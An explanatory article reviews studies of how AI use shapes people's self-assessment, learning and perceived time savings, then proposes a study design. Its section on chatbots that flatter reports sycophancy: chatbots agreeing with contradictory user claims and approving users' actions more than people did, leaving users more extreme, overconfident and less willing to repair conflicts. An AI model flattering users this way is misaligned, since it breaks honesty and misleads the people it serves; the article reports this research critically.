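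When and how help arrives may also matter. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments, with 2,440 people, on why people fail to notice how much they rely on outside help. Participants judged themselves more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose it. Chatbots answer at once, and search engines now show AI summaries that users didn't request. In their fourth study, Marcoccia and colleagues tested advice that appeared automatically, but they didn't ask for confidence, so its effect on confidence can't be compared with that of requested advice.

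### Chatbots that flatter

Some chatbots affect self-judgment more directly, by agreeing with whatever the user believes, which researchers call sycophancy. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot says yes when asked whether movies are getting longer, and also when asked whether they are getting shorter.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots also made people rate themselves higher relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which is the same kind of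 comparison with others that Kruger and Dunning used.

Neither result measures overconfidence in the sense of calibration, because political opinions have no score to compare certainty with, and nobody tested participants' intelligence or empathy. A higher self-rating could even be more accurate for someone who had underrated themselves. But the chatbots had done nothing to make anyone more intelligent, so the rise didn't reflect a real change. In the noise-plus-bias account, the rise would count as added optimism, which changes the quartile graph without any change in insight.

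*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports a similar effect on moral judgment. Across eleven models, AI approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Discussing a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot just once made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

### Advice that corrects overconfidence

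AI can also help people judge themselves more accurately. *Knowing (not) to know*, by von Zahn and colleagues, describes two experiments in which experts made a series of predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Some experts, chosen at random, saw explanations of how the AI reached its predictions. Their confidence matched their performance more closely than the other experts' did, and they handed over more predictions and made better choices about which ones.

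The experts' calibration improved only when the explanations revealed that the AI reasoned differently from them, and their confidence also fell overall. Lowering everyone's confidence improves calibration in any overconfident group, even if no one learns which of their predictions are good. The experts' confidence also followed their performance somewhat more closely, which suggests they gained a little real insight, but some became less confident on tasks they were doing well.

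Experts in that study trusted themselves too much until the AI's reasoning made them hesitate. In other settings, AI advice has no such effect. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described people who sometimes overrode an AI that put the chance of a statement being true at 95 percent. The team compared their decisions with those of an ideal reasoner to separate two possible mistakes, underrating the AI and overrating one's own information. The second was an important part of the problem. These people were too confident because they didn't take the advice, unlike the people who answered film questions, who became too confident by following it.

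## Do people overrate what they learn and how much time they save with AI?

People expect AI to save them much more time on short, simple tasks than it does, and experienced programmers made a similar mistake about the tools of early 2025. The evidence that students overrate what they learn with AI is weaker. Their scores while using a chatbot can be a poor guide to what they can do without it, but it is less clear that students mistake one for the other.

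### Practice with GPT-4, then an exam without it

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describe an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students had four 90-minute math sessions that covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students did practice problems and then took a closed-book exam on the same concepts. For students who practiced with AI, the practice score reflected what they and the AI did together, while the exam measured their unaided ability.

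The researchers assigned whole classrooms to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes, others also had a plain GPT-4 chat window, and a third set had a GPT-4 tutor whose hidden instructions contained the solution and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. The school had already placed students in its regular classes at random, so the groups should have been alike at the start.

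| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI | Rating of own exam, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% | – |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42% | 27% | No clear difference |
| GPT-4 tutor | 65% | 32% | Higher |

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 10 points. These estimates adjust for students' earlier grades, their teachers and the graders. The simpler, preregistered comparison showed a drop of 3.5 points, or about 11 percent. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, but the figures here come from the working paper.

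Bastani and colleagues concluded that the drop came from students copying answers and so missing the practice. GPT-4's mistakes probably weren't the cause, although it was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the practice problems it got wrong, but there was no clear sign that they did.

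### Did the students notice?

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. The plain GPT-4 group's ratings did not differ clearly from the textbook group's, and Bastani and colleagues call the students' perceptions overly optimistic.

That conclusion is less certain than the exam result. Exam scores fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. On a similar scale, students' ratings of their exam performance fell by 0.02 and their ratings of their learning fell by 0.08, each with a margin of error of about 0.15. People's impressions usually follow their results only loosely, so if students had partly noticed the drop, their ratings might have fallen by a third as much as their scores, or about 0.07. The survey was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from no drop.

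The wording of the exam question causes another problem. Students chose from "Excellent," "Above Average," "Average," "Below Average" and "Very Poorly." Everyone in a classroom had practiced with the same tool, so even if the whole class did a little worse, a typical student comparing themselves with classmates could correctly answer "Average."

The tutor group gives better evidence of overrating. Its exam scores matched the textbook group's, but its members rated their exam performance 0.13 higher. The researchers calculated that chance would rarely produce such a difference, but for this question they didn't account for having assigned whole classrooms to groups, or for the same students answering after up to four exams. Both omissions probably make the result look more certain than it is.

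The researchers also asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up for a chatbot's help. The plain GPT-4 group offered about 2 minutes more than the textbook group, and the tutor group offered nearly 4 more. The researchers took this as a possible sign that students overvalued AI. But both tools had sharply raised scores during practice, so giving up a few minutes for help on an exam was sensible, whatever the students thought they had learned.

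### Why easy study can feel like learning

A Brazilian experiment found a similar loss after a longer delay. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students to study topics in artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent right and the other group 68.5 percent. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 85 students took the test, and losing that many could have made the two groups less alike.

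Barcaui studied memory, not students' beliefs, but the theory behind the experiment suggests why those beliefs might be wrong. Some ways of studying, such as recalling a fact without looking it up, feel harder and produce worse results at the time but make the knowledge last. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call these "desirable difficulties." A student who thinks ease is a sign of learning will overrate any method that makes studying easier, whether or not it involves a chatbot.

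Students don't always overestimate what they gain from AI. KQED reported on an experiment with fewer than 200 Harvard physics students, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class, and in less time. They also felt more engaged and motivated with the AI tutor. In the experiment on predicted test gains described earlier, students who had been using AI slightly underestimated how much it would raise their scores.

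### The heaviest users in a class of 88

A study from South Korea has become a popular example of AI users who feel they have learned more than they have. According to Sungkyunkwan University's press release, *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*, 88 university students worked through high-school material in three stages: reading about a concept, solving problems, and checking their answers. The researchers randomly chose the stage at which each student could use GPT-4o.

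In the Korean study, students who used AI while solving problems scored higher on a later test than students who used it only while reading about the concept. Students were randomly assigned, so the difference is evidence about the effect of using AI at different stages. It doesn't contradict the Turkish result, because both Korean groups used AI.

The finding that attracted attention is that, within the problem-solving group, students who usually relied heavily on AI scored lower than the others but reported more learning and satisfaction. The researchers did not assign anyone to be a heavy user, so this is a correlation, and the group was small, with about 29 students if the three groups were equal in size. The release's subtitle, "High Dependency Lowers Actual Test Scores," makes a causal claim that this evidence does not establish.

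Weaker students may rely on AI more because they need more help, and they would score lower on any test. The gap between how much they think they learned and their test results could then be the same pattern Kruger and Dunning found in 1999, with heavy AI use as a marker for low scores.

This would make heavy users' ratings too high for their scores, but not higher than everyone else's, so something else must have raised them. Perhaps AI's tidy explanations gave heavy users a false sense of understanding, as the university suggests. Or perhaps people who are enthusiastic about AI both use it more and give higher ratings to a lesson that includes it.

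The release describes the lower scores only among students who used AI to solve problems, which favors the university's explanation. Weak students should do badly whichever stage they were assigned to, so a drop confined to that group would suggest that how they used AI mattered. But with so few students in each group, a difference between the groups' correlations could easily be due to chance.

Illingworth (2026) acknowledged in the newsletter *You Did Not Learn That With AI* that the sample was small, but wrote that the false confidence "is coming from the tool" because the AI tool was the variable. In this finding, however, the variable was how much students usually relied on AI. All of them used GPT-4o at some stage, and the release mentions no group that studied without it.

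### Seconds saved on simple tasks

Time savings are easier to study than learning because researchers can measure expected and actual savings in the same unit. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,691 Americans and 24 short tasks. The tasks ranged from easy ones, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming one Olympic medalist, to harder ones, such as adding seven numbers or naming five medalists.

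In the main experiment, 600 people read descriptions of the tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without help. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o, and timed them with a hidden timer. These participants also rated their mental effort on a 7-point scale.

| | Predicted time | Measured time | Predicted effort | Measured effort |
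|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| With AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Saving | 55.7 s | 7.5 s | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted their own working time well but thought the AI would take half as long as it did. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and waiting for and dealing with the reply took 38. AI made people 10 seconds slower on the easy tasks but saved 7.5 seconds overall, so if easy and harder tasks were equally common, it must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones.

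AI did make the tasks feel easier, though by less than people had predicted. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that AI often provides no meaningful savings of time or effort, which fits their time results better than their effort results. In another of their experiments, people who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who chose to work alone. But people may have chosen AI because they found a task hard, so the randomized comparison deserves more weight.

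The same team had found much the same in an earlier experiment with 1,237 people. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that people expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds. It produced no clear saving overall, although it was about 26 seconds faster on the harder tasks. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but using it took them nearly two minutes longer. GPT-4o's replies were long and technical, and people spent much of their time trying to understand them. People who used AI often were no better at predicting the saving than people who rarely did.

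The 55.7 seconds are a forecast by people who had not done the tasks, so they don't show how much time anyone felt they had saved. Yu and colleagues came closer to measuring that in their third experiment, with 592 people. They randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks with AI available, and said how far they agreed that working alone was faster. People generally agreed, correctly. Those who had started with AI agreed less, and they used AI on 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent among those who had started alone. A little experience with AI made people's judgments worse, but it didn't lead most of them to think that AI was faster on easy tasks.

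Yu and colleagues also concluded that people underestimate how often they use AI, because one sample said they would use it on 33 percent of tasks and another used it on 47 percent. But the first sample was asked how they would "prefer" to complete each task, which is different from forecasting what they would do, and the second sample had a chatbot directly under the answer box.

### Programmers who felt faster

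The best-known case of people misjudging AI's effect on their speed comes from METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

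Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward they estimated the cut at 20 percent. Tasks actually took them 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

The measured times were also self-reported, since the programmers recorded how long they spent on each task. The totals contradicted their overall impression. Their forecasts for single tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would take long. Judging how much time AI saves is harder, because a programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and has to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

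The final estimate of 20 percent may also reflect the earlier forecasts. Each programmer had predicted the benefit of AI once per task, and may have remembered those predictions better than the work. Or they may have mistaken ease for speed. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, and screen recordings showed that the programmers spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output or doing nothing.

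The study had only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to other kinds of programming. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less to add. Programmers working on new projects or unfamiliar code might well have been faster with AI.

### METR's results with newer tools

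METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers now finished tasks faster when they could use AI.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial: forecast by economists | −39% | – |
| 2025 trial: forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | – |
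| 2025 trial: programmers' forecast | −24% | – |
| 2025 trial: programmers' estimate afterward | −20% | – |
| 2025 trial: measured | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment: ten returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment: 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours," referring to work that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others from taking part.

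The experiment was missing the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most. Random assignment can't correct for that, so METR thinks its results probably understate the real time saving. It believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of how much AI helps programmers, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it helps. We don't know whether programmers still overrate AI, because METR's update doesn't compare the second group's forecasts with its results. If the returning programmers did save 18 percent of their time, believing that AI saves 20 percent would now be about right.

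METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking mainly how much more value they created with AI. Value can differ greatly from speed. For example, AI might save someone days of work on a data dashboard that has little value to them and that they would never have built by hand. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, respondents said they created 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. Comparing that range with the 19 percent slowdown can't show how much people overrate AI, because the range is a change in value and the slowdown is a change in time.

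O'Reilly also noted that METR's own research staff reported the smallest gains, and described them as the people most aware of the bias. Knowing about the 2025 result may have made their judgment more accurate, or it may only have led them to give lower numbers. We can't determine which from a survey without timings.

### Regression and the choice of tasks

Yu and colleagues and Becker and colleagues compared averages for everyone and did not sort people by their results. The average gap between expected and measured time savings is therefore not the regression artifact behind the 1999 graph, and neither is the average overestimate of test scores, for the same reason.

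The choice of tasks can still mislead, just as it can when people are tested on questions that a chatbot gets wrong. Someone who expects AI to save 10 minutes on every task may be right on average but seem overoptimistic if a researcher times only the tasks on which it saves no time.

Both teams studied work where AI could help little. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that took less than five minutes, and METR's programmers worked on code they knew thoroughly. People who had seen AI save hours on other work may have expected it to help here too. Their forecasts were still wrong, since people could see that the task was adding two numbers and still expected AI to be quicker. But the gap between 55.7 and 7.5 seconds is weak evidence about long tasks, where people could just as well underestimate the saving.

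### Do people misjudge other tools as badly?

Yu and colleagues argue that the illusion is specific to AI. They asked part of the prediction group about help from another participant, whom they described as highly intelligent. People expected this helper to save them about 11 seconds, compared with 56 seconds for AI. But the researchers never timed anyone working with a human helper, so the comparison shows that people expect more from AI, not that they overestimate it more. People may have overrated the human helper too, since explaining a sum to someone else could easily take longer than doing it.

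In their earlier article, Yu and colleagues wrote that people seem reasonably well calibrated about many other mental aids, because they rely on them more when a task is hard or taxes their memory. That shows people know when help is more useful, but not that they know how much time a calculator or a written note saves. The programmers in METR's trial also had a good sense of which tasks were long, yet they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

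Some evidence suggests that the problem is older than chatbots. Bastani and colleagues cite 2019 research that found a mismatch between how much students felt they had learned and how much they had actually learned. The eight experiments on outside help described earlier also found that people often fail to notice how much they depend on it. Testing whether AI is worse than other tools would require an experiment that timed people with a chatbot, a search engine and a calculator on the same tasks and asked them to estimate how much time each one saved.

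## What would a sound study of AI and self-assessment look like?

A sound study would test people's skill before any of them used AI, then randomly assign them to work with or without it. Participants would separately estimate their joint score with the AI, their unaided ability and the AI's accuracy. Several researchers have used parts of this design, and the plan below combines them. It uses sixty multiple-choice questions in three sets of twenty.

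| Stage | What participants do | AI available? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | Answer 20 questions, rate their confidence in each answer, estimate their score | No |
| Main test | Do the same with 20 new questions, and estimate the AI's score | Depends on the group |
| Retest | Predict their score on 20 more questions, then answer them | No |

Each set of questions serves as the pretest for a third of the participants, the main test for another third and the retest for the rest. This way, an easy set can't make one stage look easier than another.

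### Three estimates instead of one

In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, AI users estimated that their score without AI would be about five points lower than their score with it. If researchers asked a vague question such as "How well would you say you do on questions like these?", they wouldn't know which score people meant.

Each estimate also needs a true value to compare it with. The researchers can mark the answers a person handed in and the chatbot's replies. Unaided ability is harder to check, because someone who has just read a chatbot's reply can't then answer the same question unaided. That is why nobody could check what those AI users thought they would score alone. In this design, everyone predicts their retest score just before taking the retest, so the researchers can check each prediction.

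Participants estimate a number of right answers, which avoids both the confusion that ranks cause and Hiller's objection to rating scales.

### Why the pretest comes first

The pretest measures skill on separate questions, as McIntosh and colleagues recommend. Dunning wrote in The Psychologist that his group now does this whenever it can. The pretest also records how much each person overestimated their score before using AI.

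The closest model for this step is an experiment by Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. They randomly gave 493 participants an AI's estimates for half of the photographs, and used everyone's judgments on the other half to measure skill and calibration. AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average, and it helped most when people were bad at the task and knew they were.

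However, Caplin and colleagues mixed photographs judged with and without AI help to spread fatigue evenly. AI users had help in blocks 2, 3, 5 and 8 of the eight blocks, so only one of the four blocks that measured their own skill and calibration came before they had seen the AI. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments moves toward the confidence of an AI they work with, so some of these measurements may already reflect the AI's influence. Putting the whole pretest first avoids that problem, and fatigue matters less in this design because the unaided group goes through the same three stages.

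### Random groups and equal exclusions

After the pretest, a computer randomly assigns each person to a group, and all the groups take the main test during the same period. A comparison group from an earlier study is not an adequate substitute, since two unaided groups differed by nearly three points on the same LSAT questions.

Researchers should remove careless participants before assigning anyone to a group, since those exclusions can't make the groups different. Caplin and colleagues asked their attention questions at the start and let only people who answered correctly continue. Exclusions during the main test are riskier because unaided people finish much faster than chatbot users, so a single minimum time removes more unaided people. Researchers should keep everyone who starts the main test, or at least rerun every analysis without exclusions and report both sets of results, as McIntosh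 and colleagues did.

Researchers also need to know that the unaided group isn't using AI. Someone taking an online test at home can easily open a chatbot in another window, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Shaw and Nave ran their first study in private cubicles on the laboratory's own computers. Researchers can also record when people paste text into an answer box, though this misses answers that people retype.

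The analysis should compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the chatbot. In their second study, Shaw and Nave also compared people who had opened the chat at least twice with people who had opened it once or never. The frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so differences between the two groups may come from the people rather than the chatbot.

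### Varying how often the AI is right

The main test has four groups. One works alone, one uses an ordinary chatbot, and two use a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers control. For the last two, the researchers prepare a right and a wrong reply to every question. A computer then picks at random which questions get the wrong reply, so that one group sees 12 right replies out of 20 and the other 18.

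The two controlled groups show whether people's estimates follow the AI's accuracy. Suppose people average 12.5 right answers with the weaker chatbot and 17 with the stronger one, but estimate 15 and 15.5. A study that used only the weaker chatbot would report that AI makes people overestimate themselves by 2.5 points, and one that used only the stronger chatbot would report an underestimate of 1.5 points. Comparing the two groups shows that scores rose by 4.5 points and estimates by only half a point, so people's estimates barely followed the AI's accuracy.

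Researchers have already varied AI accuracy both between people and from puzzle to puzzle, as this design requires. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) randomly assigned people to an AI that judged statements truthful or deceptive and was right either 54 or 89 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave chose at random whether the AI would be right on each puzzle, but they used only seven puzzles, so the number of wrong replies differed from person to person. Giving everyone in a group the same number of wrong replies, either 2 or 8 out of 20, avoids this variation.

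How sure the AI sounds should stay the same in both groups, because it can change people's judgments by itself. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They all saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94 percent of the time. One group saw the AI's original, cautious probabilities, one saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, and one saw only its verdicts. Only the cautious version changed how people later judged cells without AI.

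Testing whether people can learn to read an AI's confidence requires a separate experiment. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people judged whether an AI was right and got feedback after each judgment. Each group saw an AI that was overconfident, underconfident, ordinary, or most confident when it was wrong. The researchers kept the AI's accuracy at 50 percent in every group, so nobody could beat chance by always or never trusting it.

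The group with the ordinary chatbot is still necessary, because real chatbots don't make mistakes at random. They may fail more often on hard questions, where people might be more suspicious. The researchers should draw the questions at random from a large bank, without looking at which ones the chatbot gets wrong. They should also choose a task on which the chatbot still makes a fair number of mistakes. LSAT logic questions no longer qualify, because newer models get nearly all of them right.

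### Paying for honest confidence

People may report more confidence than they feel, or answer without thinking. Researchers can use a scoring rule to pay them based on their stated confidence and whether they were right. Under a good rule, people can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

The most common one is the quadratic rule. It gives the person a chance of winning a prize equal to

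1 − (x − p)²

Here p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose Maya believes an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. The last column shows a simpler rule, 1 minus the absolute difference between x and p.

| Maya says | Chance of prize if right | Chance of prize if wrong | Overall chance, quadratic rule | Overall chance, simple rule |
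|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 75% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |

Maya does best by saying 70 percent under the quadratic rule, but by claiming to be certain under the simple rule. A researcher who used the simple rule would therefore be rewarding people for looking overconfident.

The rule sets a chance of winning rather than an amount of money because many people dislike risk. If Maya earned cash in proportion to her score, she might say 50 percent to guarantee a steady payment. With a single prize, she wants the best chance of getting it. Caplin and colleagues picked one of each person's judgments at random and used such a rule to set the chance of a $5 bonus. They gave few details of the formula but told people that honest answers would maximize their chances. In the blood-cell experiment, the chance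 of a $4 bonus was 1 minus the average squared error in the final test, and 77 percent of participants won it.

The quadratic rule penalizes small exaggerations only lightly. If Maya reports 90 percent when she believes 70, her chance of winning falls by four percentage points, which is worth 20 cents on a $5 prize. The rule removes the reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't make people think hard about their answers.

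Estimates of a total score need a rule too, and the obvious one, rewarding only guesses close to the real score, is misleading. Suppose Omar thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the chatbot is good at these questions and he will score 18, and a 40 percent chance that it is bad and he will score 8. His average expectation is 14, but under this rule he should guess 18. If many people like Omar are right about those chances, they will score 14 on average and seem to overestimate themselves by 4 points, though none of them has misjudged anything.

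In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues announced a bonus for close guesses but ended up paying it to everyone. With the quadratic rule, the chance of a prize would be 1 − ((estimate − score)/20)², and Omar would do best by guessing 14.

### The retest without AI

The retest shows what people can do alone after working with AI, and whether the experience has changed how they judge themselves. People who credit themselves with the chatbot's work should predict higher scores than people who worked alone throughout, but they should not score higher.

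The blood-cell experiment shows the value of a retest. Participants judged 100 cells with feedback, then 100 with the AI's prediction shown after each judgment, then 180 with neither. They were far too confident at first. For the group that saw the cautious AI, the researchers' fitted curve implies that when people put the chance of cancer at 90 percent, the cell was cancerous about 68 percent of the time before they worked with the AI and about 77 percent of the time afterward. The other two groups hardly changed.

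People in the cautious group became less extreme in all their judgments, but not clearly better than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones or at knowing which cells were difficult. In terms of the noise-plus-bias account, AI had changed their bias without improving their insight. A retest that measured only the average gap between confidence and accuracy would not have distinguished the change in bias from an improvement in insight.

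No group in that experiment worked entirely without AI, so the results show how the three versions compare but not how people would have changed without it. The retest also came in the same session. A second retest weeks later would show whether the change lasts, though some participants would drop out.

### Analyzing the results

For the main result, the researchers calculate each person's difference score on the main test, average these scores within each group, and subtract the unaided group's average from the AI group's. This shows whether AI makes people overestimate their scores.

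To find out whether AI changes the Dunning-Kruger pattern, they then fit a line to everyone's difference scores without dividing anyone into quartiles:

difference score = a + b × skill + c × AI + d × (skill × AI)

Skill is the pretest score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. AI is 1 for people who had the chatbot and 0 for people who didn't. Among unaided people, b is how overestimation changes with skill, and it is negative if less skilled people overestimate themselves more. AI's effect on the overestimation of a person of average skill is c, and d is how much AI changes b. Because everyone takes the pretest before using AI, the chatbot can't narrow the spread of skill scores the way it narrowed the spread of joint scores in earlier studies.

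AI can still change d without changing anyone's insight. Suppose that, with or without AI, people estimate their own score by starting from their group's average, adding 4 points out of optimism, and adjusting by a quarter of the difference between their actual score and the average. Suppose also that the chatbot raises the average from 10 to 14 and helps low scorers most.

| | Score alone | Guess alone | Difference score | Score with AI | Guess with AI | Difference score |
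|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (one standard deviation below average) | 6 | 13 | +7 | 13 | 17.75 | +4.75 |
| Strong (one standard deviation above average) | 14 | 15 | +1 | 15 | 18.25 | +3.25 |

The gap between weak and strong people falls from 6 points to 1.5, so d is 2.25, a large effect. But guesses rise by a quarter of a point for each point of score in both groups, and nobody has become a better judge of their own work. A claim about insight must therefore be based on how closely guesses follow scores, or on whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

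Luck in the pretest makes b and d look smaller than they are. To correct for this, researchers can split the pretest into two halves, predict each person's score on one half from their score on the other, and use the prediction as the measure of skill. Luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, so it no longer biases the estimates. Caplin and colleagues used a version of this method and found that calibration mattered more for the benefit of AI than their first analysis had suggested, though the new estimate was less precise.

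The test also needs to keep most scores away from the top and bottom of the scale, so that people can guess too high or too low. For example, unaided people might get about half the questions right and AI users about three quarters. If many people still guess 20 out of 20, a censored model, like those described earlier, can treat that answer as "20 or more".

Finally, before collecting any data, the researchers should run the full analysis on simulated people whose self-judgment is unaffected by AI. With the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 of 1,000 simulated data sets should produce a false alarm. A much larger number means the analysis itself is creating effects. This check would expose an analysis that follows only people who misjudged themselves at first. The simulation must also match the claim being tested. For a claim about insight, it should include a chatbot that narrows the spread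 of scores, as in the table.

The same check is useful for claims about who benefits from AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) examined 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. After accounting for calibration, Martin found that those who were less accurate alone improved significantly more with AI. But a radiologist who had bad luck on the cases read alone will also seem to improve later. The link is convincing only if the study uses one set of cases to measure a radiologist's ability and another to set the baseline for improvement.

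### Why meta-d′ misleads when a machine supplies the answer

Metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, makes sense when a person's answer and confidence both come from evidence in their own head, but not when they copy the answer from a chatbot.

Suppose each question has two options and the chatbot picks the right one 84 percent of the time, whichever option that is. Maya copies every reply, so her answers have a d′ of about 2. She can't tell which replies are wrong and is 80 percent confident in all of them, so her meta-d′ and her efficiency are both 0. An efficiency of 0 implies that she has no insight at all, but the measure compares her confidence with evidence that only the chatbot had.

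Suppose the chatbot also displays an informative confidence level with each reply, and Maya copies that too. Her meta-d′ rises to about 2 and her efficiency to about 1, even though she still hasn't thought about any of the questions. An efficiency of 1 would normally mean that she makes perfect use of what she knows.

Even without AI, the ratio becomes unstable when d′ is small. McIntosh and colleagues had to remove six extreme values, all from weak performers. The measure also works best with two-option questions, so they cut their puzzles from four possible solutions to two.

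In the proposed study, meta-d′ is therefore suitable only for the pretest and retest, and only with two-option questions. For the main test, the researchers should report plain sensitivity, which shows whether a person's confidence would help someone else decide which answers to check. They could also ask a random subset of participants to answer and rate their confidence both before and after seeing the chatbot's reply, which would separate people's own judgment from their judgment of the chatbot. Only a subset should do this, because committing to an answer first may change how much people rely on the AI.

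### How many people the study needs

The number of people needed depends on how much individual difference scores vary. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, their standard deviation was about 3.3 points with AI and 4.8 without. To detect a difference δ between the averages of two groups, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3.3² + 4.8²) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80 percent power). Detecting a one-point difference takes 7.84 × 33.9, or about 266 people per group, so four groups need about 1,060 people. Detecting a half-point difference would take four times as many.

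By the same formula, Fernandes and colleagues' study of 245 AI users and 207 unaided people was large enough to detect a difference of about 1.1 points. That was nearly enough to find a one-point effect of AI, if there had been one.

The pretest can reduce the number of people needed. If people's difference scores on the pretest and the main test correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the pretest removes a quarter of the variation, and 200 people per group are enough. The researchers should still recruit more than that, since some people will drop out.

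Detecting a change in the pattern takes a much larger sample. Suppose AI shrinks the gap in overestimation between people one standard deviation below average in skill and people one standard deviation above it by one point. The slope then changes by only half a point per standard deviation of skill, and the same formula gives about 1,060 people per group. If the pretest has a reliability of 0.65, luck in the scores obscures differences in skill, and the number rises to about 1,600.

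In an experiment with 732 participants, Caplin and colleagues estimated that people whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.35 percentage points more from AI, with a standard error of 0.54. A study with that standard error has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is about 1.5 points or larger. A claim that AI erases or reverses the Dunning-Kruger pattern therefore needs a much larger study than a claim about average overconfidence.

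### Studies that already meet part of the standard

| Study | Compares AI with no AI | Measures skill on separate questions | Varies AI accuracy | Pays for honest confidence | Retests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplin and colleagues | Yes, at random | Yes, but partly after people had used AI | No | Yes | No |
| *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* | No | Yes, beforehand | No, varies how sure the AI seems | Yes, in the final test | Yes |
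| Shaw and Nave, first study | Yes, at random | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fernandes and colleagues, second study | Yes, but perhaps not at random | No | No | Announced a bonus for close guesses | No |

Only Fernandes and colleagues asked people to estimate how many questions they had got right, so the studies with stronger designs can't be used to check their result directly. Researchers could add that question to any of the other experiments with almost no extra work.

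### A checklist for reading a published claim

1. What were people judging? An estimate of a joint score says nothing about what they think they could do alone.
2. Did a similar group work without AI at the same time, and how far off were its estimates?
3. Did chance decide who got AI, and did the researchers exclude about the same share of each group?
4. How often was the AI wrong, and did the researchers choose questions because it failed on them?
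5. If the claim compares skilled and unskilled people, did separate questions measure their skill?
6. Did the researchers sort people by their errors, or by anything calculated from the same score, before comparing them?
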